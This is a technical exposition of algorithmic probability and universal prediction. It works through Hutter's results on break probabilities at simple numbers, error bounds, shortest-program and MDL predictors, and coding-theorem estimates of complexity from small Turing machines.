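The theorem leaves the constant factors open, so actual figures require a specific prior. Suppose half the weight goes to "ones for ever" and the other half to the hypotheses "n ones, then a zero". A code divides this second half among the values of n, giving a share of 2^(−ℓ) to a value with an ℓ-bit codeword. The first bit of the codeword selects one of two formats. In one, n is a power of two and the remaining bits give the exponent in the Elias gamma code. In the other, they give n itself in the Elias delta code.

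The gamma code writes a number in binary after a run of zeros, one fewer than the number has binary digits. The number 20 is 10100 in binary, which has five digits, so its codeword is 0000 10100, or nine bits. The delta code first uses the gamma code to write how many binary digits the number has, then writes those digits without the leading 1. Since 2^20 has 21 binary digits, its delta codeword has nine bits for the number 21 and 20 for the remaining digits, or 29 in total. The shares add up to exactly 1 in each code.

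With the selecting bit, 2^20 has a codeword of 10 bits through its exponent and another of 30 bits through its digits. The second adds almost nothing, so the share of 2^20 is about 1/1,024. To get the break probability we divide this share by the total weight of the hypotheses that still fit the data, in the same units. "Ones for ever" contributes 1. Breaks after 2^20 ones or later contribute 28/1,024 through exponents of 20 or more and 27/1,024 through the digits. The break probability is therefore

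(1/1,024) / (1 + 55/1,024) = 1/1,079, or about 0.00093.

One step later, only the 30-bit codeword for 2^20 + 1 is available, and the break probability is 2^(−30) / 1.0527, or about 8.8·10^(−10). It has dropped by a factor of about a million. (Just below 2^20 it is 1.8·10^(−9), twice as high, because those numbers have one binary digit fewer.)

Under Laplace's rule the break probability is 1/(n + 2), which has no such jumps. Hutter also considers a variant that gives half the weight to a coin that always shows ones and spreads the other half evenly over all possible biases. The variant's break probability is 1/(n + 2)².

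| Ones so far | Toy prior | Laplace's rule | Laplace's rule, half the weight on "always ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 3.5·10^(−3) | 9.7·10^(−4) | 9.5·10^(−7) |
| 2^10 + 1 | 3.5·10^(−6) | 9.7·10^(−4) | 9.5·10^(−7) |
| 2^20 | 9.3·10^(−4) | 9.5·10^(−7) | 9.1·10^(−13) |
| 2^20 + 1 | 8.8·10^(−10) | 9.5·10^(−7) | 9.1·10^(−13) |
| 2^30 | 9.4·10^(−4) | 9.3·10^(−10) | 8.7·10^(−19) |
| 2^30 + 1 | 8.8·10^(−13) | 9.3·10^(−10) | 8.7·10^(−19) |

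After 2^20 ones, the toy prior's break probability is about 970 times that of Laplace's rule, but one step later it is less than a thousandth of the Laplace figure. The toy prior's break probability is slightly higher at 2^30 than at 2^20, although the run is a thousand times longer. All exponents from 16 to 31 have nine-bit gamma codewords, so the peaks at powers of two stay the same height over that range while the weight of later breaks shrinks.

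Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance of its failing to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. The toy prior gives a chance of about 8.9·10^(−10), which is about 600 times smaller. But 742 years later, after 2^21 sunrises, the toy prior's chance of no sunrise the next day would jump to 1 in 1,077.

Over an endless run, the toy prior still has a far smaller total error than Laplace's rule. The break probabilities of Laplace's rule add up to 13.4 after 2^20 symbols, and the sum grows without limit. The toy prior's break probabilities add up to less than ln 2, or about 0.69, over the whole infinite run, because half its weight is on the right hypothesis from the start.

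The toy prior misrepresents M by treating 2^20 + 1 as an ordinary number. On a universal machine, a program for 2^20 needs only a few more bits to add one, and 2^20 + d takes about K(d) more bits than 2^20. The peaks of M therefore have slopes, and a theorem that holds up to a constant factor is too coarse to distinguish 2^20 from its immediate neighbour. M also has many more peaks. The toy prior treats 1,000,000 as an ordinary number, with a break probability of 1.8·10^(−9), while a universal machine can use short programs for powers of ten, factorials and any other computable series. The number of bits each of these takes depends on the reference machine, so the choice of machine also affects which peaks are highest.

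### Other computable sequences

Nothing in the lower bound depends on the symbols being ones. Hutter's general result covers the probability that M gives to a wrong symbol at position n of any binary sequence x₁x₂x₃…:

2^(−K(n)) ≤ M(wrong symbol | x₁…xₙ₋₁) ≤ 2^(2Km(x₁…xₙ) − K(n)),

where both inequalities hold up to a constant factor. (For the run of ones we counted the symbols already seen, while here n is the position of the next one. K(n) and K(n − 1) differ by at most a constant, so this makes no difference to the result.)

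The proof of the lower bound puts a wrapper around each program that prints x₁…xₙ₋₁. The wrapper contains n, runs the program until it has printed n − 1 symbols, then prints the wrong symbol and halts. It adds K(n) + c bits to each program, where c is a constant, so the wrapped version has 2^(−K(n)−c) times the original's weight. Together, the wrapped versions have at least that fraction of M(x₁…xₙ₋₁), so M gives the wrong symbol at least that conditional probability. The bound holds even when the data are the binary digits of π and n = 2^20.

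The upper bound uses the same prefix-free trick as before, since a string made of the correct sequence up to some point and then a wrong symbol is never the beginning of another such string. To approximate the probabilities of these strings, a program needs a description of the correct sequence, which takes Km bits. This puts a factor of 2^(Km) into the bound on the numerator. The denominator, M(x₁…xₙ₋₁), may be as small as 2^(−Km), so dividing by it puts a second factor of 2^(Km) into the overall bound.

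This makes the bound very weak. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, it contains a factor of 2^200, so it exceeds 1 and excludes nothing until K(n) is above 200. Leaving aside the constants, that cannot happen before n reaches about 5·10^55. By comparison, the bound on the total error for the same sequence is 69.3. The factor may be large even for the run of ones. If the shortest program for endless ones has 10 bits, the factor is 2^20, about the size of the jump in the toy prior. The theorem does establish that M's errors on any computable sequence rise and fall with 2^(−K(n)) as n goes to infinity, but it gives no useful figure for any n that anyone is likely to encounter.

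### The chance that the run ever breaks

The probability that a zero ever appears after n ones is at least the sum of M(1^j 0) over all j ≥ n, and equals it up to a constant factor. This sum tends to zero as n grows, because the whole series converges, but it falls more slowly than any computable function that decreases to zero.

Let f be such a function. For i = 1, 2, 3, …, let nᵢ be the first number at which f drops below 4^(−i). A program given i can find nᵢ by computing f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on until a value is below 4^(−i). So K(nᵢ) is at most K(i) plus a constant, and K(i) is at most 2 log₂ i plus another constant. A break after exactly nᵢ ones therefore has a probability of at least c/i² for some fixed c > 0.

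For any n with nᵢ ≤ n < nᵢ₊₁, f(n) is below 4^(−i) because f decreases. The possible break at nᵢ₊₁ is still ahead, so the probability of a later break is at least c/(i + 1)². As i grows, 4^(−i) shrinks much faster than c/(i + 1)². From some point on, the probability of a later break therefore exceeds f(n), and the ratio of that probability to f(n) grows without limit.

The function f can decrease extremely slowly. For example, let f(n) be 1/k, where k is the number of times one has to apply log₂ to n before the result is at most 1. For n = 2^65536, a number with 19,729 decimal digits, k is only 5. This f is computable and decreases to zero, so the probability of a later break eventually exceeds it. The probability stays this high because some enormous numbers have very short programs, and at any point in the run more of these numbers are still to come.

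In the toy prior, where only powers of two have short codewords, the probability that the run will ever break falls faster, at roughly 1/log₂ n. It is 5.1% after 2^20 ones, 3.3% after 2^30 and still 0.33% after 10^100. The variant of Laplace's rule with half its weight on "always ones" gives 1/(n + 2), or about one in a million after 2^20 ones.

Under Laplace's rule, a run of ones will eventually break with probability 1, however long it has been. After n ones, the rule gives k further ones a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which goes to zero as k increases. After a million black ravens, the chance that the next million are all black is about one half, and in an infinite population the chance that all ravens are black is zero. Hutter objects that this contradicts scientific practice, since people firmly believe that all ravens are black after seeing a tiny fraction of them. He counts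 it as an advantage of M that its probability for "ones for ever" tends to 1. The advantage is limited, because M converges so slowly that no computable formula can give, for every level of confidence, a run length after which M has reached it.

### Bounds on the errors still to come

On an endless run of ones, the errors after step n add up to at least the sum we have just examined. Because that sum shrinks so slowly, no computable upper bound on their total can tend to zero, even for a sequence this simple.

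Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, proved the bound that Hutter applied to the repeated image, which is [K(μ | x) + K(n)] · ln 2 plus a constant after data x of length n from a source μ. The proof compares M with a predictor that imitates it for the first n symbols and then discards all its weights. The predictor gives each hypothesis ν a new weight of 2^(−K(ν | x)), which is large if the data make ν easy to describe. A program that knows n can approximate this predictor from below, so M dominates it with a factor of about 2^(−K(n)). If y is what comes after x, it follows that

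M(y | x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(n)) · 2^(−K(μ | x)) · μ(y | x)

for some constant c, and taking logarithms gives the bound. The term K(n) is the cost of specifying when to reset the weights.

After about a million ones, the K(n) term can add about 20 to this bound, whereas the bound on total error is the same at every length. The K(n) term reflects a loss that can actually occur. Suppose the source produces n ones and then zeros for ever. Given the n ones, this source can be described as "switch to zeros now", so K(μ | x) stays below a constant. But M gives the first zero a probability of only about 2^(−K(n)), so its logarithmic loss on that symbol is K(n) · ln 2, up to a constant. In the toy prior, this loss is 7.0 if the zeros start after 2^20 ones and 20.8 if they start one step later.

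The same problem arises when a fair coin happens to land on one n times in a row. M then gives another one a probability close to 1, but the coin still lands on zero half the time, so the expected loss on the next toss is about ½ K(n) · ln 2. Chernov and colleagues generalise this to every computable source that gives all strings a positive probability. They build a computable sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol whose alternative has a probability above 0.48 under the source. M learns to predict this sequence and gives the alternative a probability of only about 2^(−K(n)), so its expected loss at the next step is at least K(n)/3, up to a constant. A fair coin produces such data very rarely, so the total bound, which averages over all data, still holds.

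Their second theorem replaces K(n) in the bound with the complexity of the data's randomness deficiency, where the deficiency is first rounded up to an integer. The randomness deficiency of x is log₂ [M(x)/μ(x)], which measures how untypical x is of the source μ. If the source produces only ones, the deficiency after n ones is log₂ M(1^n), which lies between a negative constant and zero. The bound on future errors is then the same constant at every length, instead of growing with K(n).

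The theorem also needs a different version of K(μ | x). In the example with the switch to zeros, the deficiency and the ordinary K(μ | x) are both small, so M would violate a bound that used them in place of K(n). The ordinary K(μ | x) is small only because the end of the data marks the switch. Chernov and colleagues therefore use programs that read the data without an end marker and may stop after an initial part of it. Longer data then never makes a source harder to describe. A row of ones with no end marker gives such a program no information about n, so describing the switch again takes the full K(n) bits.

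The new bound helps when the data contain the relevant number. In the paper's example, a block of n zeros followed by a one repeats forever. After the first block, a program can find n by counting the zeros before the one. The old bound is K(n) · ln 2 and the new one is K(K(n)) · ln 2, both up to constants. If K(n) is 28 bits, the usual upper bound on K(28) is about 9.3 bits, so the bound shrinks by a factor of about three.

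### Whether the peaks are a mistake

Hutter admits that extra caution at simple numbers looks odd, but does not consider it completely absurd. People anticipated major software problems for 1 January 2000. Solar eclipses and many other events happen on "magic" dates. The number of cells in an early human embryo follows the powers of two, and the petals and seeds of some flowers follow the Fibonacci numbers. Simple numbers also appear more often on the web than others.

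Most of these examples show only that simple numbers are common in data, which is a weaker claim than that long regularities tend to end after a simple number of steps. The doubling of an embryo's cell count and the timetable of eclipses are themselves regularities, rather than cases of a regularity ending. The software example comes closest to supporting the stronger claim. Programs that store only two digits of the year run out of years at a round number, and a counter with 20 binary digits overflows after exactly 2^20 steps. For runs produced by such a machine, it is good forecasting to give the run a higher probability of ending at 2^20, but it is harder to see why a run of black ravens should end there.

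Hutter concedes that nothing exceptional happens on most simple dates. He notes that the bound on total error prevents M from having high peaks too often, and he interprets the peaks as a reason to be more prepared on such days without expecting anything exceptional. The toy prior fits this reading, since after 2^20 ones it still assigns a probability of 1,078/1,079 to the next symbol being a one.

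To calculate how the peaks affect the loss, we can remove the format for powers of two from the toy prior, so that the delta code alone distributes the second half of the weight. The sequence "2^20 ones, then a zero" then has a probability of 2^(−30) instead of 2^(−11), while the same sequence with 2^20 + 1 ones has 2^(−30) instead of 2^(−31). The extra format therefore reduces the logarithmic loss by 19 bits when the break comes at 2^20 and increases it by one bit when the break comes at an ordinary number of that size. It reduces the expected loss if more than one break in twenty at around this length comes exactly at the power of two, which seems plausible for overflowing counters but not for ravens. If the run never breaks, both versions lose exactly one bit over the whole run, and the format only changes when they lose it.

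M cannot exclude breaks at powers of two, because a distribution that puts weight on them is computable and M must dominate every computable distribution. The lower bound on the break probability follows from dominance alone, so any other prior with this property has peaks at the same simple numbers, up to a constant factor. A prior without these peaks would lack the guarantee that the predictor learns every computable pattern with a total loss of roughly the pattern's program length.

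Hutter's last argument is that people often don't know when a sequence began. Nobody knows exactly how many ravens ornithologists have observed, or how many times the sun has risen. A forecaster therefore has to average over the possible lengths, which flattens the peaks. If 1,000 consecutive lengths, one of them 2^20, are equally likely, the toy prior's average break probability is about 9.3·10^(−7), almost the same as under Laplace's rule.

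Averaging lowers the peak by spreading it out. The averaged break probability stays near 9.3·10^(−7) for about 1,000 steps, until 2^20 is no longer among the possible lengths. Over those steps it adds up to about 0.0009, the same as the sharp peak put on a single step. The argument also applies only to predictors without an exact count of the symbols so far. M takes the complete sequence as its input, so it has no uncertainty about the length to average over, and its break probability keeps the full peak. The same is true of any predictor that has recorded every symbol.

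## Prediction from the shortest program alone

The universal prior M(x) is a sum over all minimal programs that print x, and the shortest of them contributes the largest term, 2^(−Km(x)). A simpler predictor keeps this term and drops the rest. After data x, it gives the symbol a the score

2^(−Km(xa)) / 2^(−Km(x)) = 2^(−[Km(xa) − Km(x)]).

A symbol that adds one bit to the shortest program scores 1/2, and one that adds ten bits scores 1/1,024. These are scores rather than probabilities because their sum over the possible next symbols can be more than one.

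When a single prediction is needed, this rule picks the symbol with the highest score, which is the one that keeps the shortest program as short as possible. The rule follows the minimum description length (MDL) principle from statistics, which is to prefer the hypothesis that compresses the data most. It is a form of one-part MDL because a single program describes everything about the data. Two-part MDL first describes a probabilistic model and then uses that model to encode the data.

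On the toy machine used earlier to introduce M, the rule and M nearly agree. After three ones, the one-bit program that prints ones for ever also fits if the next bit is a one, so a one scores 1. A zero requires the copying program followed by 1110, which takes seven bits. That is six more than the one-bit program, so a zero scores 1/64. Under M, its probability was 1/66.

Hutter found that closeness between two priors guarantees neither close predictions nor good decisions. On almost every sequence from a computable source, 2^(−Km) and M stay within a constant factor of each other, and researchers had taken this kind of closeness as a sign that two complexity measures predict about equally well. But a prediction is a quotient of two values of the prior, and the factor by which 2^(−Km) falls below M can differ between them. If that factor can be anything from 1 to f, a score computed from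 2^(−Km) can differ from M's prediction by a factor of up to f in either direction. This hardly matters if f is 2, but if f is 10^15, the closeness of the priors is almost no guide to the predictions.

### Scores of right and wrong symbols

On a computable sequence, the rule gives the symbol that actually comes next a score of 1 at all but at most Km steps, where Km is the length of the shortest program for the whole sequence. This is because Km(x) is a whole number that never falls as x grows and never exceeds Km. Whenever the right symbol scores less than 1, Km(x) rises by at least one bit. If the shortest program is 100 bits long, this happens at most 100 times. M always gives the right symbol a probability below 1, because it gives a wrong symbol at position n a probability of at least 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor.

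This comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because it leaves out the off-sequence scores, those of the symbols that do not come. A useless predictor that gave every symbol a score of 1 at every step would do even better. With M, good on-sequence predictions imply good off-sequence ones, because the probabilities of the next symbol add up to at most 1. The rule's scores have no such limit. When the right symbol does not lengthen the shortest program, it scores 1, and every other symbol still has some program and so a positive score. The sum then exceeds 1, so 2^(−Km) is not a semimeasure. On a computable sequence, it violates the semimeasure condition at all but at most Km steps.

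Hutter derives his first bound on the off-sequence scores from the strings that match the sequence up to some point and then have one wrong symbol. The last section used the fact that the values of these strings under M add up to at most 1. Since 2^(−Km) is never larger than M, its values for these strings also add up to at most 1. A wrong symbol's score is the value of its string divided by 2^(−Km(x)), where x is the data so far. This divisor is at least 2^(−Km) for the whole sequence, so the scores of all wrong symbols add up to at most 2^(Km) for the whole sequence. If the sequence has a 500-bit program, the bound allows the wrong symbol to score 1 at each of the first 2^500 steps.

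A second bound grows only with the cube of Km. It rests on Levin's theorem that Km(x) exceeds −log₂ M(x) by at most 2 log₂ Km(x) plus a constant. The score of a wrong symbol is then at most C · Km² times its probability under M, for some constant C. These probabilities add up to at most Km · ln 2 over all the wrong symbols, so the scores add up to at most C · Km³ · ln 2. For 500 bits, Km³ is 125 million, so the bound is far below 2^500 if C is moderate. But C depends on the reference machine. The conference version, *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, still described the off-sequence behaviour as unclear. The journal version contains a machine for which C is enormous.

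### A machine that defeats the rule

Fix a number s. The machine prints nothing until it has read s bits, and these s bits form a word that determines what it does next:

- If the word is all zeros, the machine prints zeros for ever.
- If the word is all ones, the machine runs some ordinary universal machine U′ on the rest of the input.
- The remaining 2^s − 2 words carry the numbers from 1 to 2^s − 2. Word number t makes the machine print t − 1 zeros and then ones for ever.

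The second instruction is there only to make the machine universal. With s = 3, for example, the six numbered words print 111…, 0111…, 00111… and so on, up to 00000111….

Now let the data be an endless run of zeros. Before step t, the data consist of t − 1 zeros, and their shortest program has s bits. The all-zero word, which has s bits, prints another zero. Word number t, which also has s bits, prints exactly t − 1 zeros and then a one. Neither symbol needs a longer program, so both score 1. This tie occurs at every step up to 2^s − 2. If the rule breaks ties in favour of ones, it is wrong at each of these steps. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 gives each symbol 1/2, as if nothing were known about the sequence. The ties end at step 2^s − 1, when the numbered words run out and a program for a break has to go through U′.

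M uses the same programs but counts them all. Before step t, the words that fit the data are the all-zero word and the words numbered t or higher. There are 2^s − t of these, all with equal weight, and only one prints a one next. Ignoring the small contribution of U′, M therefore assigns a one probability 1/(2^s − t). For s = 3 these probabilities are 1/7, 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The table gives some values for s = 64.

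| Step t | Words that print a zero next | Words that print a one next | Rescaled score of a one | Probability of a one under M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^64 − 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 5.4·10^(−20) |
| 2^63 | 2^63 − 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.1·10^(−19) |
| 2^64 − 100 | 99 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.01 |
| 2^64 − 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

M's errors over these steps add up to about s · ln 2, because they add up to about ln 2 each time the number of fitting words halves, and 2^s words can be halved s times. For s = 64 the total is about 44, whereas the rescaled scores of a one add up to 9.2·10^18. A forecaster who received a million symbols per second would wait about 585,000 years for the ties to end. M's errors do grow during the run, reaching one half at step 2^64 − 2, but the bound on total error permits this.

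Any program for U′ runs on this machine after a 64-bit prefix, so by the usual standard the machine is as reasonable as U′. But the constant C in the cubic bound must be at least 2^52 for this machine. After a single zero, M is close to 1 and 2^(−Km) is 2^(−64), so the factor C · 64² in Levin's theorem must be at least about 2^64.

The example shows that no moderate off-sequence bound holds for all such machines, though a machine with a simple design may not have this fault. On every universal machine, the score of a break after n identical symbols equals 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor, by the same argument as for M. On the machine above, that factor is large enough to allow 2^64 steps of ties. Hutter leaves open whether some universal machine has a constant of reasonable size, and he expects that any such machine would be natural in other ways too.

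### Noisy data and wrong decisions

On noisy data the rule has a more basic defect, which no choice of machine can remove. Km is a whole number, so the only possible scores are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If a coin shows a one with probability 3/8, the score of a one is always at least 1/8 away from the truth, however many tosses one has seen. Rescaling does not help, because it produces only values of the form 1/(1 + 2^z) with a whole number z, such as 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. If the probability is 5/12, which is midway between 1/3 and 1/2, the error is always at least 1/12. M's predictions converge to the true probability for both coins. Paul Vitányi and Ming Li had concluded from the agreement up to a constant factor that maximising 2^(−Km) is asymptotically as good as maximising the true probability, but Hutter points out that this does not follow.

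A wrong probability does harm only if it leads to a different action from the right one, so Hutter constructs a choice in which it does. The next symbol is a one with probability 2/5. Betting on a zero loses 1 if a one comes, betting on a one loses 2/3 if a zero comes, and a hedge always loses 3/8. At the true probability, each bet has an expected loss of 2/5, so the hedge is best. But a predictor will choose the hedge only if it gives a one a probability between 3/8 and 7/16, and the rescaled scores never fall between 1/3 and 1/2. The rule therefore bets at every step, and its expected loss is 2/5 instead of 3/8, about 7% more than necessary. By adjusting the losses, Hutter can raise the excess to almost 20%. This example works on every reference machine and for every sequence of outcomes.

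With a suitable machine, two actions and a fair coin are enough. If the first input bit is 1, this machine copies the rest of its input to the output, but holds the output back until a 0 arrives. To print a string x followed by a zero, the input must be 1, then x, then 0. To print x followed by a one, the input must be 1, then x, then 1, plus a further 0 to release the output. Printing a one therefore always takes one more input bit than printing a zero, and the rescaled scores are 2/3 for a zero and 1/3 for a one.

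Suppose someone has to predict the tosses of a fair coin. The loss is 1 for predicting a zero when a one comes, 2/3 for predicting a one when a zero comes, and 0 for a correct prediction.

| Prediction | Expected cost according to the scores | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| One | 4/9 | 1/3 |

The rule predicts a zero at every toss, and its loss averages 1/2 per toss when it could average 1/3. Over a million tosses the extra loss is about 167,000, and it keeps growing with more tosses.

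Hutter makes the machine universal by having it run U′ on whatever follows an initial block of s + 1 zeros. These extra programs can change the rule's choice only if U′ compresses the record of tosses by at least s − 2 bits. The probability that it ever does so is at most 2^(−(s−2)), or about four in a million for s = 20. If it never does, the rule takes the worse action at every toss.

M avoids the mistake for the same reason as in the run of zeros. The output x followed by a one has one program ending in each of 10, 110, 1110 and so on, each one bit longer than the last. Relative to the single program for x followed by a zero, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Apart from the contribution of U′, M therefore gives both symbols a probability of 1/2, and an agent using M takes the action with the lower expected loss.

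Hutter shows how to build a machine with this fault for any table of losses in which no single action is best for every outcome. He expects the rule to fail for some sources on every machine, but has not proved it. He says he is not suggesting that the rule fails on sequences that occur in practice, and he thinks it plausible that minor extra assumptions about the source or the losses would be enough to prove that it performs well. His examples are consistent with this view, since the coin-flip example requires a machine that treats zeros and ones differently, and the hedge example requires a true probability that falls into a particular gap between the available scores.

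### Why prefix complexity fails

2^(−K) fails completely as a predictor, even without noise, although the prefix complexity K differs from −log₂ M by no more than a logarithmic term.

The difficulty is that programs for K must halt. If a program prints x followed by a zero and halts, a fixed number of extra instructions can change the final zero to a one. K(x0) and K(x1) therefore differ by at most a constant for any x. If the constant is 10 bits, the rescaled score of a one can't fall below 1/1,025, even after a billion zeros. Km avoids this limit because its programs may print zeros for ever, and a break after n zeros takes about K(n) more bits to describe.

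The constant can also make a predictor choose the wrong symbol every time. Hutter builds a new machine from a universal machine U′ for halting programs. If the input starts with 1, the new machine runs U′ on the rest and appends a one to the result. If the input starts with 00, it runs U′ on the rest and appends a zero. The input 01 produces the empty string. The shortest program for a string that ends in a zero is then exactly one bit longer than the shortest program for the same string ending in a one, so a predictor that minimises K always predicts a one and is wrong at every step on an endless run of zeros.

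In addition, 2^(−K) lacks properties that 2^(−Km) has. As a run of zeros gets longer, 2^(−K) tends to zero, while a source that produces only zeros gives the run a probability of 1 at every length. So 2^(−K) does not dominate even this simple source. It can also rise when a string gets longer. Because 2^20 is a simple number, a run of 2^20 zeros can have a higher value than a slightly shorter run, although every sequence that begins with the longer run also begins with the shorter one.

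Prediction from K does not improve when the program is also given the length of the string. The complexity becomes K(x | length of x), and 2^(-K(x | length of x)) is at least as large as M up to a constant factor, so it dominates everything that M dominates. But the complexities of x0 and x1 still differ by at most a constant, so the predictor is just as bad. Hutter concludes that a larger function predicts better only among semimeasures.

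### Models with probabilities of their own

Two-part MDL corrects the defect on noisy data, because the models it selects can assign any computable probability, such as 3/8. A model ν with weight w takes −log₂ w bits to describe, and encoding the data x with it takes another −log₂ ν(x) bits. The method selects the model with the smallest total, which is also the one with the largest product w · ν(x). Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, distinguish two ways to predict with it. The static method selects the best model for the data so far and uses that model's prediction. The dynamic method finds the best model for each possible continuation separately and compares the products.

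Suppose a class contains only two models, a fair coin and a coin that always shows zero, each with weight 1/2, and the first toss shows a zero. Multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gives this toss yields 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the other, so the static method selects "always zero" and gives a one on the next toss a probability of 0. The dynamic method compares the best product for two zeros, 1/2, with the best product for a zero and then a one, 1/8. After rescaling these to sum to 1, it gives a one a probability of 1/5. The Bayesian mixture gives 1/6.

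Poland and Hutter prove that both methods converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, assuming only that the true source is among the countably many models. For any bounded loss function that the predictor knows, the average excess loss per step also tends to zero. Two-part MDL's average excess loss in the hedge example would therefore tend to zero, provided the class contains a coin with probability 2/5.

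The guarantee on convergence speed is much weaker for MDL than for a Bayesian mixture. If the true source has weight w, the mixture's expected squared errors add up to at most ln(1/w). The bound is 1/w + ln(1/w) for rescaled dynamic MDL and 21/w for static MDL. With a weight of 2^(−20), the three bounds are about 14, one million and 22 million.

*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) explains the gap for models that each predict a single sequence. MDL follows the simplest model that fits the data until that model makes a mistake, then moves on to the next simplest that fits. If the true model is the millionth in order of simplicity, MDL can make 999,999 mistakes before reaching it. A Bayesian who predicts with the weighted majority of the remaining models eliminates at least half of their total weight with each mistake. If each model's weight is inversely proportional to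 the square of its position in the order, the millionth model has a weight of about 2^(−41), so the Bayesian makes at most 40 mistakes.

A simplified form of the machine with the numbered words shows that the bound for dynamic MDL is close to the best possible. Poland and Hutter take N models of equal weight. One predicts ones forever, and the others predict a switch to zeros after 0, 1, 2, … ones. If the data are all ones, rescaled dynamic MDL gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 for the first N − 1 steps. Over those steps, the squared errors for the two symbols add up to (N − 1)/2, which is about half of 1/w.

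The bound can also be nearly exact when all the models are coins. In another of their examples, the true coin is fair, and N others have probabilities of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. With equal weights, the expected squared errors of static MDL add up to at least (N − 4)/84. For a million such coins this is about 11,900, compared with a bound of 13.8 for the mixture. The squared error after n tosses shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the total is large only because the errors continue for so long. Poland and Hutter consider such errors tolerable in practice, unlike those of a predictor that stays at 1/2 for N − 1 steps, and they suggest that the cumulative error may be the wrong measure of convergence speed. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) shows that for coins, mild conditions on the weights are enough to make the total comparable with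 the mixture's.

One can also apply two-part MDL to the class of semimeasures behind the universal prior. The largest product w · ν(x) then agrees with M(x) up to a constant factor for every string x, so it is closer to M than 2^(−Km) is. The error bound still grows exponentially with the length of the source's description. For a computable source with a 100-bit description, the bound on the total squared error of dynamic MDL without rescaling is 8 · 2^100, about 10^31, while the mixture's bound is 69. In their 2005 paper, Poland and Hutter leave open which conditions make convergence in this class fast. They suspect that even for coins with computable biases, convergence may be fast for many biases but not all.

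## Estimating algorithmic probability by running small machines

No program can compute K(x) or m(x), so researchers have to estimate them for particular strings. They often compress the string and measure the result, but compression programs add so much overhead that they hardly distinguish between strings of less than about 100 bits. Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil suggested using the coding theorem in reverse. Their coding theorem method finds how often small Turing machines print the string and takes minus the logarithm of that frequency as an estimate of K(x). In *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), they hoped that this would lead to a definition of complexity for short strings "independent of any constant".

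### How the count works

The machines have a tape that is unlimited in both directions, with a 0 or a 1 in each cell. A machine with n states has a table with 2n entries, one for each combination of a state and the symbol under the head. An entry either makes the machine write a symbol, move one cell left or right and enter one of the n states, or makes it write a symbol and halt. That gives 4n + 2 options per entry and (4n + 2)^(2n) machines. Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, covered all machines with up to four states as follows:

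1. Start every machine on a blank tape, once with a 0 in every cell and once with a 1.
2. Discard any run that goes beyond a fixed number of steps.
3. When a machine halts, take the contents of all the cells its head has visited as its output.
4. Divide the number of runs that print x by the number of runs that halt. This is the frequency D(x), and −log₂ D(x) is the estimate of K(x).

Choosing the step limit is difficult because no general method can determine whether a machine will ever halt. For up to four states, mathematicians know the largest number of steps that any halting machine takes on a blank tape, so a machine that runs longer will never halt. In 2012 nobody had established this number for five states, and the best candidate was 47,176,870. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing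 Machines*, stopped the five-state machines after 500 steps. They saved time by skipping machines that obviously never halt and by inferring a machine's output from that of its mirror image, but the run still took 18 days on 25 processors.

| States | Machines | Step limit | Share that halts | Different outputs | Longest output (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1 | 33.3% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 6 | 30.4% | 22 | 4 |
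| 3 | 7,529,536 | 21 | 28.5% | 128 | 7 |
| 4 | 11,019,960,576 | 107 | 27.1% | 1,832 | 16 |
| 5 | 26,559,922,791,424 | 500 | about 26% | 99,608 | 49 |

We can do the count by hand for machines with one state. On a tape of zeros, only the table entry for 0 matters. Two of its six options halt, one printing 0 and the other printing 1, and the other four move the head across blank cells forever. So a third of the machines halt, each output has a frequency of 1/2 among those that halt, and the estimate for each is one bit.

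All machines count equally here, whereas m gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Simple outputs are still more frequent, because a short computation leaves most of the table unused. A five-state machine that writes a 1 and halts at its first step uses one of its ten entries, and the other nine can contain anything. One machine in 22 does this. No other machine outputs a single 1, since every step that doesn't halt moves the head to another cell. About 26% of the machines halt, so the output 1 has a frequency of (1/22)/0.26, or 0.175, among those that do. Each further entry that a computation uses divides the number of matching machines by 22, which is equivalent to adding log₂ 22, or about 4.5, bits to a program's length under m.

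### What the tables contain

The 20 most frequent outputs of the five-state machines fall into seven groups. Every string in a group has the frequency shown.

| Strings | 3 states | 4 states | 5 states | Estimate of K from 5 states (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.175 | 2.51 |
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.0996 | 3.33 |
| 000, 111 | 0.0112 | 0.0188 | 0.0237 | 5.40 |
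| 001, 011, 100, 110 | 0.0108 | 0.0180 | 0.0229 | 5.45 |
| 010, 101 | 0.0100 | 0.0171 | 0.0220 | 5.51 |
| 0000, 1111 | 0.00097 | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 7.93 |
| 0001, 0111, 1000, 1110 | 0.00053 | 0.0019 | 0.0034 | 8.19 |

The estimates exceed the lengths of the strings because a machine that prints a string and halts must also encode where to stop. The five-state machines print every string of up to 11 bits, all but two of the 4,096 strings of 12 bits, and about half of the strings of 13 to 15 bits.

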